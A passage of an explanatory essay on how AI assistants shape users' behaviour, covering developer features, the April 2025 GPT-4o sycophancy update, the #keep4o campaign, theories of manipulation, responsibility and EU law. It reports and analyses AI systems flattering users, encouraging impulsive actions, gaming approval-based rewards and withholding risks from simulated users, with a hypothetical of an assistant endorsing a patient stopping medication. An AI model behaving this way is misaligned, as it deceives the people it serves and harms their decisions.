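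The second figure is more trustworthy. In the first experiment, people who had just played a bot were more likely to suspect that their next partner was also a bot, which could explain their selfishness. That partner had also had the same treatment, so each player's mistrust could reinforce the other's. In the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger stopped pairing players by treatment, and the difference in suspicion disappeared. Part of the remaining effect seems to come from reduced empathy. People felt less empathy when they learned they would play a bot, and those who felt less cooperated less later.

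Like the caption study, this comparison concerns the label "bot" and would apply to every kind of assistant. Other experiments that Gu and colleagues review concern what a machine does. In one, people whom an AI had treated unfairly became less willing to punish an unrelated person's wrongdoing. Harrell and Traeger point out that this experiment included no fair or neutral AI for comparison, so dealing with any AI might have had the same effect. In another experiment, seeing machines with social and emotional abilities led participants to regard people as less human and to be more tolerant of people being mistreated.

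Some theories go much further than this evidence. Marketing and media researchers use the term "robotoid humanness" for a drift in which customers feel most competent when they suit a machine's pace and logic. *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic* (Tangermann, 2026) describes three stages: the customer enters an artificial social world, the chatbot forms a distorted statistical picture of them, and the customer gradually adapts to that picture. This is a framework, despite the word "study" in the headline, and nobody has yet tested it in the real world.

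### Does a compliant partner spoil people?

Harrell and Traeger also varied the first partner's strategy, and this part of their experiments bears more directly on how developers should train assistants. Some partners always cooperated, some never did, some chose at random, and others played tit for tat, answering cooperation with cooperation and refusal with refusal. The partner's strategy affected how people later treated a stranger, and the effect was about the same whether they had believed the partner was a bot or a person. People seem to learn conduct from a program and apply it to someone else.

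People whose partner had always cooperated treated the next person better, which suggests that compliance does not simply spoil people. Compared with people who had faced a random partner, their odds of cooperating with this stranger were 1.86 times as high in the first experiment and 1.60 times as high in the second. Partners who never cooperated had a harmful effect, which emerged over the following rounds. In the second experiment, the benefit of a cooperative partner faded within about five rounds, while the harm from an uncooperative one lasted to the end.

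The same data give some support to the worry about pushovers. During the first ten rounds, people exploited a bot that always cooperated more than they exploited a supposed person who did the same. Tit for tat, which retaliates against selfishness, was followed by the most cooperation with strangers, with odds 3.11 and 1.93 times as high as after a random partner. The uncertainty ranges for the two strategies overlap, so its advantage over unconditional cooperation is only suggestive. Still, it fits the kind of assistant that Gu and colleagues recommend, which stays respectful without flattery and answers demeaning requests calmly but firmly.

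A program that chooses between two moves in a game is very different from an assistant that drafts emails and listens to complaints about a boss. Doing what a user asks also differs somewhat from cooperating in a game, where the partner gives something up. Gu and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which some people would use a model tuned to defer and others would use a model tuned to maintain its position, while researchers track how both groups treat other people. Until someone runs this experiment, the evidence that machines affect how people treat others mostly concerns the label "AI" and simple programs, and little of it concerns the deference that ratings might encourage.

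## Developers' documents: intended features and effects found later

The researchers in the previous section chose which effect to test. With a commercial product, outsiders have to infer the developer's aims, mostly from what the company has published. Announcements and policies show declared intent, but they may leave out motives the company would rather not advertise, and they can't cover effects that nobody there had thought of.

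### Praise for "please" and reminders to stop

Some real products resemble the household assistant in the introduction, which praises children for courtesy. Some parents had complained that giving orders to a smart speaker was making their children rude. In April 2018 Amazon announced a children's version of its Echo Dot speaker, whose assistant, Alexa, would thank children for asking nicely when they said "please". Google announced a similar setting called Pretty Please the next month and released it that November. With both settings, a child who forgets to say "please" still gets an answer.

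Both companies advertised that they wanted to change how children speak, and they used praise to do it. Ratings played no part, so even complete success would not be evidence about the effects of feedback training. Success is also hard to judge, because parents mostly care how a child talks to people rather than to an assistant.

Break reminders are meant to affect how long people use an assistant. In August 2025 OpenAI began interrupting long ChatGPT sessions to ask whether it was a good time for a break. It said in the same announcement that it didn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. Since January 2026 California has required companion chatbots to give break reminders at least every three hours to users known to be minors. If a company adds reminders only to comply with this law, they reflect the legislature's aim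 rather than the company's.

A reminder to take a break doesn't change the model's other answers. If the model has learned from ratings to be agreeable, a user who gets one reminder also gets dozens of messages that make it pleasant to keep chatting.

### Ending abusive conversations

Some features that seem meant to teach users manners have a different stated purpose. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the company developed this mainly as part of exploratory work on the possible welfare of AI systems, though the feature also had some relevance to alignment and safeguards.

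Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic examined the model's preferences and found that it strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks. The model also showed what looked like distress when real users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations where it could. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and presents letting Claude end conversations as a precaution with little downside in case it does.

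The details fit that aim much better than they would fit an attempt to improve users' manners. Claude may end a conversation only after several attempts to redirect it have failed, or when the user asks. Anthropic tells it not to do so if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can immediately open a new chat or continue from an edited earlier message. If Claude can suffer, ending the conversation stops that exchange, and the user loses very little. Anthropic reserves the feature for what it calls "extreme edge cases", whereas a developer who wanted to teach courtesy would respond to everyday rudeness, as Alexa responds to every "please".

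Some users may still become more polite because Claude can leave. By Anthropic's own account, that would be a second-order effect.

### The ban on cruelty to Claude

In October 2026, Anthropic announced new rules for users, partly to deal with abuse of its models (*2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026). The rules took effect on 12 November. The *Usage Policy* now prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The company said the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*). Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and research on models remain allowed. Goa (2026) points out in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that someone can swear at Claude for breaking their code, or write a torture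 scene with it, without violating the policy.

It is less clear whom the ban protects. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) considers three possibilities: the model; the user, because the behavior they practice may shape their habits and sense of what is acceptable; and everyone else, including people the user later talks to and future models trained on records of how people treated current ones.

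The ban appears in a list of cruel or psychologically harmful conduct, alongside harassing people and glorifying cruelty to animals, so its place in the policy doesn't settle why Anthropic introduced it. Its history suggests that it was meant to protect the model. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the ban as an extension of its existing approach to abusive conversations. Goa quotes Jackson Stakeman, a manager at an AI services firm, who considers the debate about consciousness a trap and thinks a better reason for the rule is that AI systems reflect what people put into them. That may be a good argument for the ban, but it isn't evidence of Anthropic's own reason.

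Claude's ability to end conversations remains the main means of enforcement. Anthropic can also warn, restrict or suspend people who break its usage policy, but *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) notes that the new wording does not explicitly mention banning users for cruelty to the model. Anthropic hasn't given a precise threshold either. According to Goa, it has never published figures on how often Claude ends a conversation. Without them, outsiders can't tell how many people have encountered the feature or whether they behaved differently afterwards.

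The ban on cruelty to Claude might have more influence on people who would never break it, because it affects what they believe about Claude. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in a September 2026 essay that Anthropic's reasoning is circular, because the company trains Claude on a document that treats its moral status as uncertain and Claude then behaves as though the uncertainty were real. Suleyman is confident that AI systems feel nothing, though no one has established this. But he does point to a possible effect on users. Someone who sees Claude leave a conversation, and then reads that the rules forbid cruelty to it, may conclude that it can be hurt. Anthropic has not said that it wants people to believe this.

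The same policy restricts how other companies may influence people with products built on Claude. Companies may not use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions, or deceptive techniques intended to cause emotional harm. These rules mostly target deliberately designed features. Suppose a company chose among versions of its app by counting return visits, and users slowly became dependent on the app. If nobody intended the dependence and the app deceived no one, the company might have broken neither rule.

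### The update that made GPT-4o flatter people

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, is the best-documented case of a developer discovering an effect it hadn't planned. The main sources are OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from the week of the rollback, and its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated 2 May 2025.

OpenAI said it aimed to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. It had developed several changes separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and then combined them in one model. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

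OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, in line with the company's written rules and liked by users. Each signal has a weight, so adding one can reduce the influence of the others. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

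Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings they score 0.4 and 0.9. One change gives the users' ratings a fifth of the total weight. Another improves the model's memory, which lets it tailor its flattery to the user and raises the flattering answer's score on the primary signal to 0.7.

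| Version of the model | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| With thumbs ratings only | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| With better memory only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| With both changes | 0.72 | 0.74 |

A team testing either change would find that candour still wins. Only the combined model learns to flatter.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But such A/B tests count thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A model trained to collect thumbs-up ratings should also collect more of them in a test, whether it has become more helpful or just more flattering, so the test couldn't provide an independent check on the new reward signal.

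OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them reported that this version of GPT-4o felt "slightly off". They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. Its research on emotional reliance was also not yet part of the release process. OpenAI weighed the staff's concerns against good test results and released the model, which it later called "the wrong call".

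The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

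In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it blamed a combination of changes and called this an early assessment. It has not published the weights, or the results of removing one change at a time, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence on that point. OpenAI's case does show that such an effect can get past a large developer's checks and reach a product that 500 million people were using each week.

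The accounts may also leave out part of why the good test results mattered. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users had been more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose. OpenAI says it measures usage patterns, but its account doesn't include this result. Wanting people to return is compatible with wanting to serve them well, but it is a different aim from making a personality more intuitive.

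OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking its release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early, and explain even subtle updates to users. It also said it would give users more control over the assistant's personality.

Most of these measures address the failures that OpenAI described. Its promise to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" is riskier. Training on long-term satisfaction would penalise flattery that people come to regret, but it could also reward a model for changing what satisfies them. Training for well-being has the same problem, as described earlier.

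Neither account covers whether the update changed anyone's tastes or opinions, because OpenAI reported only on how the model behaved. Most users had the flattering version for less than a week.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People became much more attached to GPT-4o over the longer period in which they used its other versions. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested under the slogan #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Sam Altman said the company had underestimated how much some of the things people liked about GPT-4o mattered to them. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, and said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

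ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, and they had to select it themselves, so its share among them must have been higher.

GPT-4o may not have created the taste that its defenders were expressing. They wanted a version other than the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months before the first protest. GPT-4o may have suited people who already liked warm, talkative company. Others had built their work around it, for example as a partner for writing fiction, and would have objected to losing any tool overnight. In an interview that August, Altman described users who asked for a more flattering ChatGPT back because nobody in their lives had ever been supportive of them. Their need for support must have existed before ChatGPT, though they may have learned from using it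 that a chatbot could meet that need.

OpenAI could have distinguished these explanations with a staggered release like the one described earlier, by taking GPT-4o away from a random half of its users some months before the rest. If the users who kept it longer then liked its answers more in a comparison without labels, the additional exposure would have been the cause. The protest came from people who cared enough to post, and we can't tell from it what they would have liked if they had never used the model.

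The campaign to bring back GPT-4o is better evidence that users influence the next assistant, the last step in the chain that begins with ratings. After hearing from people who had grown used to GPT-4o, OpenAI restored it and adjusted its successor to be more like it. If GPT-4o had helped form these users' tastes, it shaped the preferences that later influenced its successor, but nobody has tested whether it did.

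### Written rules on flattery, engagement and reliance

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to be sycophantic and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, because it adds something to people's lives and not because they feel compelled to return. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can just write it. Claude can also give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. More generally, Anthropic says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

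OpenAI's Model Spec also tells the assistant to avoid sycophancy. It says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question, and that a user who asks for criticism should get firm feedback rather than praise. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section telling the assistant to support people's ties to the rest of the world and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself, even when someone treats it as a companion.

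Outsiders can check the rule about phrasing by asking the same question in several ways, as in the prompt tests described earlier. Anthropic's standard for reliance is harder to apply because the result depends on when the person reflects. Someone who has confided in Claude every night for a year may sincerely endorse the arrangement, even if the prospect would have dismayed them beforehand. Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, who approves of conspiracy theories once he believes them, presents the same difficulty.

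Rules like these are good evidence of what a developer wants, but not of how its model behaves. OpenAI's written rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the April update, and Anthropic has itself measured some sycophancy in Claude. The rules also mainly cover how the assistant should treat the person it is talking to, so ChatGPT might follow all of them and still lead a million people to start saying "meticulous".

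### Four questions about an effect

An effect is a designed feature if the developer intended it and a second-order effect if not. To find out what the developer knew and did, we can also ask whether the developer foresaw the effect, measured it, and kept it after learning of it, but the answers don't change which category it belongs to.

| Possible effect on users | Aimed at? | Foreseen? | Measured? | Kept once known? |
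|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children say "please" to a speaker | Yes | Yes | No result in the announcements | Yes, as intended |
| People pause during long ChatGPT sessions | Yes | Yes | No result in the announcement | Yes, as intended |
| People are politer because Claude can leave | Not the declared aim | Anthropic doesn't say | No published figures | Unknown, as the effect may not exist |
| People act on flattery from the April 2025 GPT-4o | No, according to OpenAI | Only as a general risk of sycophancy | Not before release | No, withdrawn within days |
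| People become attached to GPT-4o | OpenAI wanted an appealing personality, not dependence | Yes, OpenAI was studying emotional reliance | Partly, in the four-week trial with MIT | Restored in August 2025, retired in February 2026 |

When a developer trains an assistant to score well with users, it is hard to say which effects were intended. It makes more sense to ask whether the developer wanted the particular behavior that raised the score than whether it wanted approval. OpenAI wanted answers that users would like, and flattery is one way to be liked, but its rule against sycophancy and the speed of the rollback suggest that it did not want flattery. Someone could argue that a developer who trains for approval intends whatever wins it. Nearly every result of feedback training would then count as a designed feature, including the farewells that Meta's chatbot learned to add because they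 earned hearts, which nobody at Meta wanted.

A developer may foresee a general problem without foreseeing its specific effects. OpenAI knew that GPT-4o might be sycophantic, and some testers thought the new version felt wrong, but neither amounts to predicting that it would encourage impulsive decisions. Silence about an effect is most misleading when the company has never looked for it, because the company can truthfully say that it knows of none, and readers may take this to mean that there is none. Outsiders can often judge a company's response most easily, because they can see which models and features it withdraws, but they may not be able to see when it first knew of an effect.

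### When a developer knows and does nothing

Some people would say that an unplanned effect becomes a design choice once the developer learns of it and leaves it in place. They would argue that a company that releases a new model every few months chooses each time among versions whose effects it has measured. If it knows that one version makes people more dependent and releases it anyway, it can no longer call the effect unplanned, even if that was true of the first release. And if only the original aim counted, a company could claim it had designed nothing objectionable by never writing the objectionable part down.

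A developer may knowingly leave an effect in place without having intended it. Removing the effect may make the product worse in other ways, or the evidence for it may be weak. For example, a developer might learn that its assistant makes people's prose more alike, but have no remedy except to make the assistant less helpful. Saying that the developer designed this uniformity would misrepresent its aims. Treating effects as design choices once developers learn of them would also give companies a reason not to study side effects they don't want to be responsible for.

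The allergy drug diphenhydramine makes people drowsy. For a company selling it for hay fever, drowsiness is a known side effect, and printing a warning on the box doesn't make it the tablet's purpose. But manufacturers also sell the same drug as a sleeping aid, and then drowsiness is the purpose. The difference is whether the seller would still want the product without the effect, since removing the drowsiness would improve the hay fever tablet but make the sleeping tablet useless.

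By this standard, a developer that knowingly keeps an effect has made a decision and may well be to blame for it, but the effect becomes a designed feature only when the developer starts to rely on it. OpenAI has said that it brought GPT-4o back partly because some users preferred its conversational style and warmth. Without the warmth, OpenAI would have had much less reason to bring the model back, so the warmth was a designed feature by August 2025. This doesn't make emotional dependence a designed feature, because a company could want a warm model that nobody depended on. If OpenAI had kept GPT-4o because dependent users would otherwise have cancelled their subscriptions, it would have been relying on the dependence too. Its announcements don't suggest this, but a company with that motive would be unlikely to announce it, so the evidence would have to come from internal records.

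## Responsibility for influence that nobody intended

People usually blame a manipulator for intending to manipulate. A salesman who flatters a customer into a bad purchase knows what he is doing. An assistant may learn to flatter from human ratings without anyone intending it, but its flattery can still lead a user into a bad purchase.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find that definitions of manipulation rely on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if influencing people raises its score in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning how its behaviour will affect some goal, whether or not it has a mind. Influence is covert to the degree that the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them, and harmful if the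 person would have been better off without it.

Two cases from earlier sections come out very differently.

| Mark | Assistant that hid the risks of cigarettes from simulated users | Spread of the word "meticulous" |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, it scored higher when users took the risk | No known reward depended on users repeating the word |
| Intent | Debatable, because the behaviour was consistent but nobody showed planning | No sign of any |
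| Covertness | Yes, users couldn't tell what it had left out | Probably, since people seldom notice whose words they pick up |
| Harm | Yes, if a real person had taken up smoking | None that anyone has shown |

The four marks of manipulation, which are incentive, intent, covertness and harm, are all hard to apply. A system can have an incentive and never learn to act on it. One definition of intent, modelled on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited, but researchers have no reliable way to tell what a language model foresees. Most users know that they are talking to an AI but not what its developer rewarded, and it's unclear which of these facts a user must be unaware of for the influence to be covert. Harm requires a judgement about which changes are bad, but without it, a program that arranges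 maths exercises to build students' understanding would count as manipulative.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* (2021) that manipulation is careless influence. On this view, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and picks a means that works, without caring whether it shows the person good reasons. A doctor and a gym salesman may be equally keen for someone to exercise, but the doctor chooses arguments that bring out the reasons for exercising. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now calls this feature "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully.

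Indifference is a good description of training on approval alone, because the procedure reinforces an answer that gets a thumbs-up whether it did so by giving a sound reason or by praising the user. Nobody has to intend the praise, but it isn't an accident either, and *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* concentrates on non-accidental influence.

A training procedure can't care about anything, so any culpable indifference must be that of a person or a company. The obvious candidate is a developer that rewards approval and never checks how the assistant gets it. A developer that tests for unearned praise and penalises it isn't indifferent, even if some flattery remains. This makes Klenk's view easier to apply than a test of intent, because outsiders can ask what a company checked without knowing what it intended.

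It can be hard to tell whether someone who influences others is indifferent to reasons. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which give most smokers no new information. A health ministry might choose the most shocking picture simply because it works, but the picture also makes a real reason not to smoke more vivid.

The spread of "meticulous" isn't manipulation on Klenk's view either, because nobody wanted users to adopt the word. Much of the influence described in earlier sections was also unintended. A developer can therefore show that its assistant doesn't manipulate anyone without settling who is responsible for the changes in users' styles and preferences.

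### The case for holding developers responsible

Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for a system's safety, even if the system is described as having intent and its behaviour becomes harder to predict. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots, suggests several substitutes for the intentions an AI system lacks, including its designers' intentions and the effects they could have foreseen. Courts also use foreseeability to judge negligence, where a person can be at fault for harm they did not intend.

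Nobody could have predicted in 2022 that podcast guests would start saying "meticulous", but the effects of sycophancy are easier to foresee now that evidence about them has accumulated. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a study in which three weeks of repeated interaction with a sycophantic assistant affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social interactions. A developer that releases a flattering assistant now can't easily claim that such effects were unforeseeable.

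Developers may have a duty to look for effects too small for any user to notice, under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent, by his formula, if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant's excessive agreement costs each of its 500 million users 10 cents a year in bad decisions. No user would sue over 10 cents, but the total is $50 million. If a $2 million study has a one-in-four chance of leading to a fix, it saves $12.5 million on average in the first year. Only the developer can add up the losses and run the study. The formula is less helpful when an assistant changes users' tastes, because nobody can say what that costs.

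If a company earns money from an effect, it also seems fair to hold the company responsible for any harm that results, whether or not it planned the effect. ArcaMax reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleges that ChatGPT agrees with users to keep them talking, because longer conversations yield more data and make people more likely to buy subscriptions.

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek bases responsibility on neither fault nor profit. In *Materializing Morality* (2006), he argues that artefacts always help shape what people do and how they see the world. A speed bump, for example, slows down even drivers who don't care about safety. Designers can't avoid influencing people, so they have a duty to anticipate that influence and consider whether it is good. For an assistant, this duty would apply to tone and length as much as to facts, and leaving the tone to whatever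 ratings produce would also be a design decision.

Verbeek admits that designers can't control how people will use their products. Energy-saving bulbs, for example, led people to light gardens and house fronts that had been dark, which cancelled out some of the saving. He therefore asks designers to use their imagination and consult likely users. This makes them more responsible for how carefully they looked ahead than for results that no careful person would have foreseen.

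### Users, raters and the sum of small choices

Users are most clearly responsible for changes they make on purpose. Someone who finds that short requests work, and drops the courtesies to save time, has made a choice and can reverse it. Users can also ask for frank criticism or switch to another assistant. Blaming the developer for every change would ignore adults' ability to decide how they write. Users are also responsible for how they act on their habits, so a manager who is curt with an assistant all day still has to be civil to the staff.

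This argument assumes that users know how they are being influenced. In the experiments described earlier, few people noticed that an assistant had changed their wording or opinions. Users can therefore be held responsible for adapting their prompts, but much less for opinions and phrases they absorbed without noticing, and children can be held responsible for even less.

Raters and users may also share responsibility for a result that none of them chose. Li and colleagues draw this lesson from social media, where users make choices but platforms influence the options and feedback they receive. Someone who likes an angry post encourages its author to write another, and a ranking system may show the post to more people. A harmful pattern can develop even when everyone involved has a reasonable goal. Similarly, annotators who prefer a warm reply and users who give it a heart are doing nothing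 wrong.

People sometimes share responsibility for harms to which each contributes very little, as drivers do for a city's smog. Drivers can find out that exhaust fumes add up, but an annotator usually can't find out how the developer will use a rating or how much weight it will have. In the introduction's example of the brisk and warm replies, the raters supplied a 73% preference for warmth. The developer chose a weak penalty for drift, which raised that to 98%, and could have chosen one that kept it at 73%.

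### The responsibility gap and its critics

Perhaps nobody is fully responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument for this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies its behaviour, and the operator is responsible for using it as the manual directs. But when a machine learns from experience, its maker no longer specifies the rules it follows, and its operator can't know them. According to Matthias, it would be unjust to blame either for behaviour they couldn't control, so society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

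This argument applies better to AI assistants than to the machines of 2004. A language model's developer doesn't write its answers, and the model's habit of saying "meticulous" may come from millions of documents and thousands of ratings. The word's spread among podcast speakers also depended on articles, friends and fashion.

One common reply is that developers control whether to release a system they can't predict. An owner who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict whom it will bite, and that unpredictability is a reason to blame the owner. The reply is strongest when the developer knows the system poses a serious risk. It is weaker for a habit that looks harmless, because every new product has some unpredictable effects and we don't blame inventors for all of them.

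Other critics object to treating responsibility as a single thing. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguish blame, the duty to explain oneself to others, accountability to the public, and the duty to prevent future harm. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to handle AI systems. If these critics are right, a company may have to explain an effect and decide what to do about it even if nobody there deserves blame when it first appears.

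This seems the most reasonable position for unplanned effects on users. Matthias's argument is a good reason not to blame OpenAI for "delve", but it doesn't excuse a developer for failing to look for effects or ignoring one it has found. The duty to look should also depend on the product. Li and colleagues propose requiring more evidence about long-term use for a persistent personal adviser than for a tool that does a single isolated task. They also warn that detecting gradual changes can require sensitive user histories, so a developer trying to protect users could harm their privacy.

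### When influence is acceptable

An assistant with no influence would be useless, since people ask for advice in order to do something differently. Li and colleagues point out that a good assistant may make someone more confident or less lonely, and that a change in a user isn't by itself evidence of harm.

In an invented example, Nadia, an accountant in her first job, used to write long, apologetic emails and doubt her work. After a year of using an AI assistant, she writes brief emails and defends her figures without hesitation. The assistant had answered her short requests just as well as her long ones, which taught her that she could be brief. It had also praised her drafts more than they deserved.

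We could ask whether Nadia would have endorsed the change beforehand. She would probably have welcomed the confidence, but she thought long emails were considerate and might have refused the brevity. This standard protects people from changes they would have rejected. Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest that a social media company could ask people how much time they want to spend on its site next month and take the answer into account. But nobody can ask about effects that nobody has foreseen, so the standard can't be applied to many of the effects discussed here. It also gives too much weight to people's earlier views. Many students would have rejected some of the opinions they came to hold at university, and this doesn't make those opinions a mistake.

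If we ask Nadia afterwards, she says she likes how she writes now and wouldn't go back. She has now written in both styles, so her opinion is better informed than it was before. But her new confidence affects her answer, because confident people tend to trust their own judgement, including their judgement that the confidence is deserved. Asking both before and after, as Carroll and colleagues also suggest, would catch changes that people like afterwards but didn't want beforehand. It wouldn't catch Nadia's confidence, since she wanted it before and likes it now.

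Now suppose someone tells her how the changes came about. She would probably stay brief after learning that she became so because short requests worked. But learning that the assistant praised nearly everything she wrote would give her a reason to doubt her confidence, which she had wanted to gain by getting better at her job. If asked beforehand, she would have preferred the confidence to the brevity, but knowing how each came about favours the brevity. Judging influence by whether she accepts it once she knows how it worked fits Klenk's view, because the answer depends on whether the influence gave her reasons.

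A poor origin doesn't always discredit a preference. Someone may love jazz only because a cousin played it, and finding this out is no reason to stop listening. The same is true of a taste for short emails. Nadia's confidence is different because it includes a belief about how good her work is, and the praise was weak evidence for that belief. She could test it by having a colleague check whether her figures have improved.

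Telling people where a change came from is also difficult. The developer would have to know the source, which for most users would require the kind of randomised comparison that companies seldom publish. People may also be unable to use the information. In one of the experiments with opinionated writing assistants, participants kept their shifted opinions even when they learned about the bias immediately afterwards. Nadia might hear about the praise, agree that it was excessive, and still feel just as sure of her figures.

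None of the three standards accounts for Nadia's colleagues, who receive her curt emails and have to challenge her figures, but haven't been asked for their consent. A user's endorsement can make a change in taste acceptable, but it can't by itself justify a change in how the user treats others.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a law on manipulation that doesn't require anyone to have intended it. Article 5(1)(a), which the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quote in full, applies only if four conditions hold together:

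1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the objective "or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision that the person wouldn't otherwise have made.
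4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The words "or the effect" were added late. The Commission's original proposal banned only systems meant to change behaviour, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The final text still contains the word "purposefully", which seems to make intent relevant again. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which discusses a draft of the law, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed reading the word as distinguishing systems that manipulate by chance from those that do so systematically to bring about an outcome.

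The Commission's guidelines similarly cover techniques that are designed to undermine a person's free choice or that "objectively aim" to do so, including those of systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. They give human feedback as an example, because a system can learn to "game" it through manipulation. They cite a 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues on the related danger of learning manipulation from training data. But if the manipulative behaviour is incidental, the system falls outside this part of the ban as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against significant harms that are reasonably likely.

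This exception gives developers a reason to look for side effects, which addresses the worry that companies will avoid studying effects they might have to answer for. Under the guidelines, a company that has tested for sycophancy and acted on the results is in a better position than one that never checked.

Suppose a man with a heart condition tells an assistant that he is thinking of stopping his tablets. The assistant has learned from thumbs-up ratings to agree with its users, so it praises his independence and doesn't mention the danger. He stops taking them and ends up in hospital. The harm is significant, and his decision may well have depended on the praise. But if he had already stopped before he told the assistant, the third condition would fail, because he would have made the same decision anyway. The experiments with simulated users showed that sycophancy often works by endorsing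 what people already want, and this condition is hardest to meet in those cases.

The Commission also says that authorities should interpret the AI Act's bans narrowly because the fines are so high. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, material distortion must go beyond lawful persuasion and have a substantial impact. The guidelines are non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, so courts have had little time to test these rules.

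A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also applies to unintended effects. Loneliness isn't on the list, so an assistant that exploits a lonely adult would usually be prohibited only if it fell under the first ban.

### Liability for defective software

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies but doesn't settle who compensates the man in hospital. He could turn to the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Under the Directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it wasn't careless, though not for money they lose, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The injured person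 must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

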